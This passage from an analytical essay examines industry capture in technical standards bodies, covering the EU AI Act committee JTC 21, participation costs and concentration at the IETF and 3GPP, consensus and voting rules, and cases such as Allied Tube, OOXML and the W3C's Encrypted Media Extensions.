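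They are right to compare standards with realistic alternatives, but the record on AI supports only part of their case. The EU passed the AI Act a little over three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, about half the time a harmonised standard takes on average. SC 42's specification on bias fits chatbots as poorly as the first draft of the Act did. Consortia may well be faster, but they also give companies the most control.

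The point about competing companies is convincing for chips and interfaces, where one company's gain is often another's loss. It is weaker for safety tests, because every frontier developer saves money if the tests are less demanding. Strict tests therefore depend mostly on the threat of regulation, which is credible only if officials can recognize a weak standard. Recognizing one takes less expertise than writing a good one, but still requires some of the expertise that Mueller and Yoo say governments struggle to hire.

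### Public questions in technical committees

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that leaving value judgements about AI to industry standards creates a "democratic deficit", an objection that would apply even if no company had undue influence. Many decisions about AI are value judgements, such as how much risk to economic or political stability is worth accepting for greater efficiency. Democracies settle such questions through institutions that answer to citizens, whereas technical committees were built to settle engineering questions.

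They do not want legislatures to write the technical rules either, because legislatures are bad at it. Under their proposal, a government would set the required outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and companies would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to develop better methods, and the government would audit them.

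Mueller and Yoo agree that standards involve value judgements, but they think a committee can make those judgements legitimately if enough different groups take part. That seems reasonable for the format of an incident report, but much less convincing for the level of pandemic risk that the public should bear, because voters cannot remove a committee member who gets it wrong.

Hadfield and Clark's proposal is also open to capture, since companies would choose and pay their regulators and might prefer lenient ones. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably be one of these companies. The proposal also depends on outcomes that a government can check, and these are scarce for catastrophic risks. Still, their objection shows that a standard can lack democratic authority without being the result of capture, and that this problem needs a different remedy. Better representation on the committee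 may reduce capture, but a decision about acceptable risk should go back to elected politicians.

### A three-part test

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about any standard. The standard is a case of capture only if the answer to all three is yes.

1. Did incumbents have disproportionate influence?
2. Did the text change because of it?
3. Was the public worse off than under a feasible alternative?

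Counting a company's seats shows only part of its influence. It can also gain influence by writing the first draft of a standard or by holding data that nobody else has. Its influence is disproportionate if its proposals succeed more often than equally well-supported proposals from others.

Answering the second question means comparing drafts and comments, and checking for innocent explanations such as a test that did not work. This will miss some agenda-setting, the channel that experts in Wei and colleagues' study named most often, because a clause that nobody was willing to propose never appears in a draft. An investigator can look for such gaps by comparing the standard with the original request or with what another body wrote on the same subject.

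The third question follows from Mueller and Yoo's argument about realistic alternatives. The alternative might be an earlier draft, another body's text, a regulation or no standard at all, but someone must have been able to adopt it at the time. People will disagree about what makes the public worse off. Where a legislature has set a goal, that goal is the best available measure. The AI Act, for example, names a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

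Unlike Carpenter and Moss's test, this one does not require intent. An engineer may sincerely believe that her employer's test is the best one, but her sincerity does not make the public safer. Evidence of intent, such as an internal email, can still help answer the second question. The shift must also last. If the committee corrects the text in the next edition, the committee made a mistake but was not captured by the industry.

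### Two invented committees

On one committee, 18 of the 24 experts work for frontier developers. The committee's standard requires every developer to test how much a model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen, and it forbids the release of any model that exceeds a fixed limit. A university group's first draft had let each developer choose its own limit. The company experts proposed the fixed limit and supplied the data to support it.

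This is not capture, because the answer to the third question is no. The companies clearly dominated this committee and changed the text, but the public would have been less safe under either feasible alternative, the university's looser draft or a government rule that was still years away.

That verdict would change if the standard also required each developer to run the test in its own laboratory, at a cost of $50 million, and the company experts had voted down a shared public laboratory that would have worked just as well. Smaller developers would have to leave the market, and the public would have less choice without any extra safety. This would be the kind of capture Stigler described, even though the limit is strict.

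The other committee has six members each from developers, universities, civil society groups and governments. Its standard tells developers to "consider relevant risks" and document the result. An earlier draft included the pathogen test, but the committee deleted the test after the developers said their internal trials had shown it to be unreliable and refused to share the results. A public institute had already used the test on two released models and got consistent results.

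Here the developers had more influence despite the balanced seats, because the committee accepted a claim from them that nobody else could check. The text changed as a result, and the earlier draft was a feasible alternative that would have protected the public better. If later editions also leave out the test, this is capture. If the institute had instead found that the test gave different results each time, the committee would have been right to delete it. The standard would be just as empty, but because nobody yet knew how to measure the danger.

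## Who takes part and who pays

Most standards bodies don't assign seats to balance a committee, so the members are whoever turns up. Somebody has to pay for their time, and companies can usually afford this more easily than universities, charities or trade unions. Companies may therefore come to dominate a committee even though no rule excludes anyone.

### What a seat costs

The largest demand on participants is time. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports interviews with a small number of experts, most of them from JTC 21's working groups. Two said a European or international standard takes between two and five years, and closer to five in a new field such as AI. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the trade union confederation ETUC, estimated that each standard takes him two hours a month in the early stages and about ten when the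 group is working through comments.

Over five years, that comes to between 120 and 600 hours for one standard. JTC 21 had 35 documents in development in July 2026. Following all of them would take an organization 70 to 350 hours a month, or between half a full-time job and slightly more than two.

Participants can't easily save time by going only to the important meetings. Civil society representatives told Galvagna that they had to attend almost every meeting before the other experts gave their views any weight. They also had to start early, when little was at stake, to be taken seriously later. Some consumer groups that missed meetings of their national committees lost their good standing under the rules, and the committees then disregarded their contributions.

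Taking part also costs money. Experts typically cover their own travel and hotels, national bodies charge membership fees, and most standards bodies sell their documents. A software company can easily afford a draft at 150 euros, but the cost of ten may matter to a charity. Access can also be slow. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation of JTC 21 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that one person from a non-profit organization needed nine months to get the committee's documents. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards for the investigation.

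Appointment through national committees favours companies with offices in several countries. A German start-up can apply to DIN, whereas a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch, and each of those bodies can appoint one of the company's employees to the same working group. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies also pay consultants to join committees in countries where they have no office. One expert described apparent broad agreement among people from seven countries who made much the same point but all had the same line manager.

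Drafting standards also takes years to learn. A newcomer has to master the jargon and the procedure, while some of the company experts have written standards for two decades. Companies may also have a text ready. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standards work, said that a project often starts with an open call for contributions, and that a company can submit its internal policy. If the group builds on that policy, the company will spend little to comply with the finished standard.

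*Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) gives an economic reason why these costs produce such unequal participation. Lending an employee to a committee costs every company about the same, but the return depends on how much the company has at stake. Suppose a clause would save a large developer 10 million euros a year and a small one 10,000. Only the large developer can justify paying an engineer to argue about it for five years. Smaller companies with similar interests can leave the work to the large one and still benefit. Members of the public, like Stigler's customers, each have too little at stake to send anyone.

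### The IETF

Anyone may take part in the IETF, and most of its work happens on public mailing lists, so it is a test of whether removing the formal barriers is enough.

The first participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) depended heavily on public money. CircleID's *The IETF Evolution* (2021) describes an early meeting of 21 people from 15 defence contractors, universities and government agencies. BBN, which operated the internet's forerunner ARPANET, sent four people, more than any other organization.

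Companies now employ most of the people who write RFCs, the series in which the IETF publishes its standards and other documents. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, studied 8,711 RFCs and had employer records for about 80% of authors from 2001 onwards. The ten most common employers accounted for 25.6% of authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020. Cisco, which makes network equipment, employed the most authors in every year, including about 12% in 2020.

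The leading group changed considerably over those two decades. Huawei's share began to rise in 2005 and peaked at 9.7% in 2018, and Google had 3.8% by 2020, while Microsoft and Nokia declined. Academics increased their share from 8.1% to 13.6%. The IETF became somewhat more concentrated but remained open to newcomers, and in recent years about 30% of each year's authors had not written an RFC before.

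Taking part also became a longer commitment. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020, so an author needed an employer willing to pay for more than three years of work instead of a little over one.

Concentration appears to have levelled off since then, according to newer data. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) covers 73,764 participants and 6,940 organizations from 2001 to 2023. The diversity of organizations grew, then stayed about the same or declined, depending on the measure. In their talk slides, Zhang and colleagues describe concentration as "(very) roughly stable", with fewer people taking part. They could identify an employer for only 41% of participants, so small changes in these figures mean little.

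### 3GPP

Participation is far more lopsided in 3GPP, where participants openly represent companies. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015) collects the meeting records of the working groups that wrote the 3G and 4G mobile standards. Gupta and Roberts worked for Qualcomm, one of the most active companies in 3GPP, but 3GPP publishes those records.

From 2005 to 2014, participants spent about 3.45 million hours in 3GPP meetings, counting eight hours for each meeting day and excluding preparation. At 1,800 working hours a year, that equals roughly 190 people working full-time for ten years.

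Many of the organizations that attended never wrote anything. Between 2005 and 2013, companies and other organizations submitted 301,316 documents, from corrections of existing specifications to proposals for new features. Of the 492 organizations that attended, nine wrote 60% of these documents and 161 wrote none. In individual working groups, the ten most active organizations wrote between 47% and 79%.

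These figures measure effort better than influence. A minor correction counts as much as a new radio technique, and the working groups approved only 27% of the documents as submitted. But taking part does seem to lead to more contributions and more influence. *Competing through cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) found that companies active in outside industry consortia contributed more to new 3GPP specifications, and that a company that had become central in the committees could influence the result further by requesting changes to ongoing work.

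The same pattern appears among the chairs, who run the meetings and judge whether a group has reached consensus. Baron and Kanevskaia compared chairs with ordinary attendees at both bodies from 2014 to 2017. The five companies with the highest overall attendance were Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm.

| Employer | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
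| Five most active companies | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Twenty most active companies | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| Any company | 86% | 97% | 52% | 73% |
| University | Under 1% | Under 1% | 14% | 8% |

Some IETF attendees gave no employer, which may exaggerate the gap in the third row, but the gap for the leading companies is too wide for the missing data to account for all of it.

A company could win these posts because others defer to it or because its engineers are the best candidates. To separate these explanations, Baron and Kanevskaia compared the people chosen in 110 appointments at 3GPP and 585 at the IETF with others who had attended in the previous year. Experience was the main factor at both bodies. IETF chairs had written 12 RFCs on average, compared with two for all attendees. Once they took experience and expertise into account, working for a leading company no longer made a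 statistically significant difference at 3GPP, but working for one of the top five still helped at the IETF.

This is surprising because IETF participants are supposed to speak only for themselves. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's explicit rules on balance may protect appointment on merit better than openness does. For instance, a 3GPP chair and vice-chair may not come from the same group of companies unless nobody else is available. But the 3GPP result rests on far fewer appointments, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Baron's research centre has also received money from Qualcomm and Intel.

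Even if experience fully explains who becomes a 3GPP chair, access to the post is still unequal, because gaining that experience costs money. The average chair had already attended 113 meetings, and an employer had presumably paid for most of them. A university that wanted to put forward a brilliant engineer would first have to send her to meetings for several years.

### Did concentration make the standards worse?

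There is little sign that broader participation led to wider adoption of internet and telecom standards. McQuistin and colleagues examined 155 RFCs that earlier researchers had labelled as widely deployed or not. Having authors from different organizations, or an academic among them, made no significant difference to deployment. RFCs were more likely to be widely deployed if they replaced an earlier version or if other RFCs soon cited them. In mobile telephony, nine organizations wrote most of the documents, yet most of the world's networks adopted the resulting 3G and 4G standards.

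A sample of 155 is small, and the labels cover nothing published after 2011. The bigger problem is that deployment is a less reliable sign of quality for safety standards than for protocols. Wide use is a reasonable sign that a protocol is good, since protocols that work badly fail in the market, but a safety standard can spread because it requires little of its adopters.

Two cases from product safety are closer to AI in this respect. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the European consumer organization for standards, described both to Galvagna. One involved an international standard on how hot the surface of a household appliance may get. ANEC brought evidence from burns hospitals that the usual temperatures were unsafe, but the industry's experts preferred to write those temperatures into the standard. Giovannini believes they wanted to avoid paying for thicker or different materials.

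Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers supplied most of the drafters of a European standard for lifts. The drafters chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for people with poor eyesight. The European Commission refused to cite the standard because it did not meet the accessibility requirements.

Giovannini was a party to both disputes, and the manufacturers might describe them differently. But the Commission's refusal supports her account of the lift dispute. It also shows that a public authority can stop a weak standard from gaining legal force, provided somebody notices the problem.

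A lift manufacturer loses very little if a button is hard to read, because the person who cannot read it did not choose the lift. AI safety standards would also mostly protect people other than the customer, so the good record of 3GPP and the IETF is weak evidence that a committee as concentrated as theirs would write good AI safety standards.

### Two counts of JTC 21

People disagree about whether JTC 21 is such a committee. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' affiliations, which became one of the issues in the European Ombudsman's inquiry. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part, or whom others described as taking part. It found 143:

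- 54 from companies
- 24 from consultancies
- 23 from universities and think tanks
- 13 from civil society
- 29 outside these four groups

It counted consultants together with companies and concluded that corporate interests made up 55% of the committee. The Commission seemed to agree at the time. It told the campaigners in writing that "the industry still represents the majority of participants", and said that highly technical standards need input from industry.

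The European Commission later gave the Ombudsman a different account. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
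| Source | LinkedIn and other websites | Answers from the experts |
| People covered | 143 of more than 200 | Not published |
| Consultants | Counted with companies | Possibly counted as independents |
| Result | 55% companies and consultancies | More than half civil society, authorities, academics and independents |

Both claims could be true, depending on how one counts the consultants. The 54 company employees and 24 consultants make up 78 of the 143 people, or 55%. Without the consultants, the corporate share falls to 38%. If the consultants count as independents, along with the academics and civil society, the independents number 60, or 42%. They would be a majority if at least 12 of the remaining 29 people worked for public authorities or for themselves, which is quite plausible.

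Another possible explanation is that the two counts covered different people. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, and civil servants have much less. Corporate Europe Observatory seems too confident in seeing no reason to expect such a bias. The questionnaire could be biased in the other direction, since people who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The Commission did not say how many experts had answered, and the full results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check.

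No single classification fits every consultant on a standards committee. Some may speak for a technology company that pays them, and others may work mostly for public authorities. Consultants also have their own interest, because a complicated standard creates demand for their advice. A useful count of participants would have to record who pays for each expert's time on the committee.

The national bodies hold the votes, so even an accurate count of experts would not show who controls them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied more than half of the members of the French and British AI committees and 30 of the 52 members (58%) of the Dutch one. Civil society supplied 4% of the French committee's members and two of the British committee's 89. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation has to present the position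 that the national committee agreed on, but can still influence how the committee reaches it.

Many members are inactive, too. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If two of those five work for large technology companies, that matters much more than whether the membership list is 38% or 55% corporate.

"Corporate" also covers companies with very different interests. More than half of the company representatives in JTC 21 worked for European firms, in fields ranging from telecoms to medical devices, and most of these firms had only one person there. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Together, these five companies had at least 15 people, slightly more than all of civil society. Corporate Europe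 Observatory named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, which fits Roberts and Ziosi's finding that several leading developers were largely absent from the formal committees. JTC 21 may be useful evidence of how large technology companies behave in such a committee, but most developers of frontier models have hardly taken part in it.

### Grants and posts for the other side

The EU funds the Annex III organizations partly to offset industry's advantage in these committees. The European Commission reported their average yearly grants to the Ombudsman. These grants cover standards work in every field, from toys to machinery.

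One full-time expert might cost 120,000 euros a year, including salary, overheads and travel. This figure is an illustrative assumption to give a sense of scale, and the true cost will vary by country and seniority.

| Organization | Represents | Average yearly EU grant | Experts it could pay for | Role in JTC 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBS (Small Business Standards) | Small firms | €1.65 million | 14 | Convenes the working group on risk and quality management |
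| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 11 | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS (Environmental Coalition on Standards) | The environment | €833,000 | 7 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 3 | Chairs the inclusiveness group; active in several working groups |

The grants total about 4.2 million euros, enough for 35 experts across all of European standardization, or 21 if each expert costs 200,000 euros. The 3GPP meetings alone took up the equivalent of 190 people's work a year. The four organizations can afford even fewer experts than the table shows, because the grants also pay for policy work, publicity and reporting to the Commission. ETUC would have to spend a third of its grant to keep one person working full-time on AI.

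The Commission points out that EU funding covers most of the four organizations' costs, that this funding has grown since 2015, and that separate grants help other civil society groups and small firms take part. Some of those groups are active in JTC 21, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. But money is still a constraint. Saint-Aubin told Galvagna that even the Annex III organizations lack the people to join every working group of a committee.

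The posts in the last column are better evidence against the charge that big companies run JTC 21. The working group that SBS convenes produced EN 18286 and is responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. Small firms have good reason to oppose a standard that only a large company could afford to follow, so a convenor from SBS is some protection against the kind of capture Stigler described.

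The inclusiveness group offers less protection against a weak standard. Small firms that sell AI systems also save money if the requirements are undemanding, so they may side with Microsoft against the consumer groups on how strict the standard should be. The group can survey the experts and recommend changes, but it does not write the requirements that companies will have to meet.

The four organizations also have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC, where many of the texts JTC 21 uses began. JTC 21's public project list named an editor for seven of those texts, and six of the editors worked for companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organization BEUC, said that joining the international committees as well would take twice the resources.

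### From presence to influence

Taking part in standards work does not guarantee much influence on the text. Giovannini told Galvagna that ANEC had worked on one standard for six years and changed a single line. ETUC commented on a 60-page standard, and its suggestions appeared in one footnote.

David Filip, who convened an ISO group on trustworthy AI and took part in JTC 21, said that industry experts are also lucky to see one to three lines of their text survive. When dozens of people edit a document for years, few contributors will recognize much of their own work in it. The interviews do not show whether companies' proposals succeed more often than equally well-supported ones from civil society.

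Some influence does not show in the wording. Filip said Saint-Aubin had shaped his group's agenda by helping to write its work plan and by drawing attention to the effects of AI on jobs. In another group, writing a standard on algorithmic bias for the engineers' association IEEE, participants without a technical background led efforts to identify whom a system might affect. They also prompted annexes on cultural differences and on how different countries' laws treat bias.

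The interviews also suggest that cost only partly explains why so few groups take part. ANEC once asked a coalition of 15 civil society organizations specializing in AI policy how to reword some ambiguous requirements in the draft AI Act, and received no feedback. Saint-Aubin thought that more money would help unions hire experts, but that they would struggle to find any because national unions do not treat AI standards as a priority. An organization with two policy staff may sensibly prefer to lobby on the law, because a single amendment can achieve more than five years of committee work.

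Some experts, including James Davenport, who represented the British standards body, saw little use in bringing in civil society groups to interpret terms that the law had left undefined. JTC 21's experts tended to avoid deciding what level of accuracy or risk is "appropriate", because they thought lawmakers should decide that. More consumer representatives would not have solved this problem, since most of the committee did not want to answer the question.

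Galvagna's interviews took place before the AI Act became law, when JTC 21 had barely begun drafting. In a later dispute, the large companies had more people, more experience and a finished text, but still did not get the standard they wanted. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there had been "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard internationally and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. Other experts objected that it did not fit the Act, and the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission also opposed adopting the international text, and the outcome was EN 18286.

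## How committees decide: consensus, votes and delay

A committee that works by consensus cannot simply outvote a minority, which helps explain how the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work in JTC 21 for more than a year. Other bodies vote, and their voting rules determine whether a company gains most by holding out, recruiting new voters or winning over a few large countries.

### Consensus and three ways of counting votes

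Under ISO's definition of consensus, opposition prevents agreement only if it is sustained, concerns a substantial issue and comes from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account. This gives the chair a lot of discretion to judge which objectors are important and when their opposition is sustained.

| Rule | Used by | What a text needs | What the rule makes easy |
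| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | Working groups at ISO, CEN and the IETF | No sustained opposition, as the chair judges it | Blocking a text, or waiting until opponents give in |
| One vote per country | ISO and IEC | Two-thirds of participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all voting countries against | Getting small countries to join before a ballot |
| Weighted national voting | CEN and CENELEC | Enough countries in favour, with larger ones counting for more | Blocking a text through the national committees of a few large countries |
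| One vote per member | W3C, when members appeal a decision | A simple majority of votes cast | Packing, which means signing up new members just before a vote |

Raising the share of votes needed to approve a standard makes a committee harder to pack, but it also lets a smaller minority block decisions. Suppose a company controls 10 of 30 votes and everyone else opposes it. To pass its own text, it would have to bring in 11 new voting members who support it under a simple majority rule, or 30 under a two-thirds rule. But under the two-thirds rule, it would need only one additional supporter to block any text it dislikes.

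### Holding out

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009; final version 2012) describes consensus as a war of attrition, in which the side that holds out longer wins. In its model, two companies each propose a standard. Each knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. They cannot compromise or pay each other, and both would rather accept the rival proposal than have no standard.

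Both companies benefit from a good standard, but the winner benefits more, perhaps because its products already comply. If the chosen proposal has quality *q*, the winner gets *W* × *q* and the loser gets *L* × *q*, where *W* is larger than *L*. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*. Delay makes the standard worth less to both companies because they discount later benefits at a yearly rate *r*.

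A company with a strong proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. If both companies follow the same strategy, the one with the better proposal always wins. Holding out therefore screens for quality, but it delays the standard.

For example, suppose that the lowest possible quality is 1, the average is 2, and the chance that a proposal exceeds quality *x* is 1/*x*². This is one case of the distribution Farrell and Simcoe use in their examples. A firm whose proposal has quality *q* then holds out for (*v* / *r*) × ln *q* years. Let *W* be 1.5, *L* be 1 and *r* be 10%. If firm A's proposal has quality 1.5 and firm B's has quality 2, A would hold out for 2.0 years and B for 3.5, so A gives in after two years and B's better proposal becomes the standard.

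Firm A concedes after two years because it would expect to lose more than it gained by waiting longer. By then it expects B's proposal to have a quality of about 3, since B would probably have conceded already if its proposal were weaker. Conceding would give A a benefit of 3, and delay reduces the value of that benefit by 0.3 a year. At two years, B's chance of conceding is about 40% a year, and winning would be worth 0.75 more to A than losing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore also 0.3 a year, and after that it would be smaller than the loss from delay.

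The two-year wait destroys 18% of the standard's value to the two firms. They would have done slightly better on average by tossing a coin on the first day, because their proposals are close in quality. Across all possible pairs of proposals, however, waiting beats the coin by about 14%. The coin is better on average when vested interest is strong. If winning is worth three times as much as losing, for example, A holds out for eight years. As a more practical alternative to the coin, Farrell and Simcoe suggest letting a neutral member break the deadlock.

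Wealth makes no difference in this example because both firms find waiting equally costly. Farrell and Simcoe concede that this may be too optimistic. Small firms often need a standard more urgently, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' proposals.

Suppose instead that each firm knows everything about the other, and that each would gain 10 million euros more from winning than from losing. A year's delay costs the large firm 1 million euros and the small firm 4 million, because the large firm can live on its existing products. The large firm can afford to fight for ten years and the small one for two and a half. The small firm knows the large firm can outlast it, so it may as well give in on the first day, even if its proposal is better, and outsiders would see a quick and friendly agreement.

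The patient side gains in this way only under certain assumptions:

- The committee needs both firms' agreement.
- The firms cannot compromise, pay each other or take the work elsewhere.
- Delay costs the patient firm less, relative to what it could win.
- Both firms know this and expect the impatient one to give in.

The last assumption matters because the theory alone does not determine who gives in. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that models of this type generally have a range of equilibria, or stable combinations of strategies. Farrell and Simcoe mention an equilibrium in which one company never concedes and the other concedes immediately. They suggest that everyone may once have expected IBM to win in computers and AT&T to win in telephones.

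The assumption that everyone prefers some standard to none can also fail for safety standards. A developer that would rather have no safety test loses nothing by waiting, so its opponents cannot make it concede by prolonging the dispute.

Holding out can also help weaker groups. In *Voting as a War of Attrition*, Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos (2019) used laboratory experiments to study committees that need consensus. They point out that waiting lets people show how strongly they feel, which may lead to the right choice more often than a majority vote. A trade union with two seats out of thirty could be outvoted every time, but under consensus it can delay a clause that would hurt its members, provided it can pay someone to keep attending.

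### How much commercial conflict slowed the IETF

The IETF is a good place to test whether vested interest causes delay, because its records are public and companies quickly became involved during the 1990s. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, final version 2012) examined 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups took up between 1993 and 2003. The drafts that became standards took 774 days on average.

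Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of email domains on a group's mailing list over the previous year that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The problem is that commercial groups may also have worked on harder technology, which would slow them down even without conflict among members.

To test whether complexity alone caused the delay, Simcoe used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control group. These often come from the same working groups and go through the same procedure as standards, so they are subject to the same slow chairs and difficult technology. But the IETF does not endorse them as standards, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If complexity were the only cause, a more commercial group should have been slower with these documents as well as with standards.

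Only the standards became slower. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the control documents. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, so the total effect was nearly eight months. The estimate is 5.4 days per point when comparing documents within the same working group, and 12.3 when allowing for drafts that switched from one type to the other. The effect was strongest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were competing to launch new products.

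Most of the IETF's slowdown had causes other than conflict. Standards took 49 days longer each year, but the control documents, which hardly anyone had reason to fight over, also took 31 days longer each year.

The study measured delay and did not test whether the more patient companies won, but it suggests that outsiders had a harder time. The gap in delay between standards and control documents was about five months wider for academic and non-profit authors than for company authors, though this estimate is less certain. Simcoe thinks this is because outsiders had less to trade, since a university cannot offer a patent licence or support for someone else's proposal in another group.

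### The packed meeting in Allied Tube

Packing a meeting with supporters works fastest where anyone can join and members vote at the meeting. The National Fire Protection Association, a private US organization, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities copy into law. In 1980, one of its expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic as an alternative to steel for conduit, the tubing that protects wires. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

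Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. Members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The association's board dismissed an appeal because the steel group had not broken any of the rules.

Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit. A jury awarded it $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it had only tried to influence governments, which US antitrust law generally permits. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. Allied had an economic interest and a vote in a private body whose decisions directly affected the market, so it was liable for that effect.

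By the three-part test, this was capture, at least for tall buildings. The steel group had disproportionate influence, and the proposal would have passed easily without its 230 recruits. The steel companies raised a legitimate concern that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, but the expert panel had approved the material, and the panel's text was a feasible alternative. The association allowed plastic conduit in buildings of up to three storeys in 1984 but not in taller ones until 1987, so builders of taller buildings had to do without it for two editions of the code.

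Antitrust law worked here because a competitor had lost money and could afford to sue. Even so, the Supreme Court did not rule until eight years after the vote. If frontier developers together weakened a safety test, none of them would lose sales, and the public would have no lost profits to claim.

### Microsoft's document format

In December 2006, the industry association Ecma submitted Office Open XML, a Microsoft document format, to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure. The specification was more than 6,000 pages long. ISO already had a standard for office documents, the Open Document Format, and some governments wanted to buy only software that used open standards.

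Sweden's committee approved Microsoft's OOXML format in August 2007 by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions, according to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007). BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports that 23 new members had joined, some only the day before. A Microsoft employee had emailed two business partners asking them to take part, and mentioned marketing activities and extra support. Microsoft's *Open XML* says that the employee withdrew the offer within hours, that IBM was calling many of the same firms to ask for no votes, and that Google had also joined late.

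The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote only because one participant had voted more than once. The rules allowed participants to join the day before. The institute had no time to hold another vote, so Sweden abstained in the international ballot.

The ballot failed on both of ISO's criteria. Participating countries voted 17 to 15 in favour (53%), and 26% of all voting countries voted no. *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reports that eleven countries had upgraded to participating status in the last two weeks, and that nine of them voted yes. Without those eleven, support among participating countries would have been eight out of 22, or 36%.

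National bodies had sent in 3,500 comments. In February 2008, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with just over 1,000 separate issues. They discussed the ones that countries considered most important and settled the rest by voting (ISO, 2008). Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. This time the format passed, with 75% of participating countries in favour and 14% of all voting countries against. Microsoft's *Open XML Overwhelmingly Approved as an ISO / IEC standard (IS 29500)* puts the count among participating countries at 24 to eight, so the format would have failed if three of them had switched from yes to no. Appeals by four national bodies failed that August (Quality Digest, *ISO and IEC members OK DIS 29500*, 2008).

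Microsoft probably had disproportionate influence, since it wrote the original text and recruited supporters in at least one country. It is harder to say whether that influence decided the result. The Swedish recruits did not decide it, because their vote never counted. The countries that joined late could have made the difference in 2008, but their timing does not show that Microsoft was behind it, and some countries may have changed their votes because the revisions resolved their objections. The public might have been better off with a slower review or improvements to the existing standard. What happened in Sweden was clearly an attempt to pack the committee, but the evidence is too weak to call the final standard a case of capture.

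### Copy protection at the W3C

In 2017, the W3C had to decide on Encrypted Media Extensions, which let a web browser play copy-protected video without a separate plug-in. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix edited the specification. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people who broke copy protection for lawful purposes, such as looking for security flaws, could still be sued under US law. It proposed that W3C members promise not to sue in such cases.

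The members did not agree on such a promise. Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, approved the specification without it in July, and the EFF appealed to the membership. In September, 108 members voted for the specification, 57 voted against it and 20 abstained. The EFF then resigned from the W3C.

The voting rule may have decided the result. Excluding abstentions, 65.5% voted in favour, enough for a simple majority but just short of the two-thirds ISO requires. It would also be hard to say that a text opposed by a third of the voters faced no sustained opposition.

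The companies behind the specification had a great deal of influence, and the promise was left out because some members refused to give up their right to sue. The third question, whether a better alternative was feasible, is harder to answer. A standard that included the promise would have been better for security researchers and hardly worse for viewers. But the main browsers already supported the technology, and the companies could have carried on without the W3C's approval. This was capture if they wanted that approval enough to accept the promise, but not if they would have carried on without it, because then the EFF's version was not a feasible alternative.

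### Why the European AI standards were late

JTC 21, the committee drafting standards for the AI Act, had a much larger job than any of these. It missed its deadlines of April and August 2025. The original schedule was unrealistic because it allowed two years for drafting and reaching consensus, which normally take about three, and many of the drafters were new to the work.

Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's December newsletter. Consensus can also create a lot of work. According to the same newsletter, the group writing the risk management standard had to go through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. Rewriting the cybersecurity draft added to the delay.

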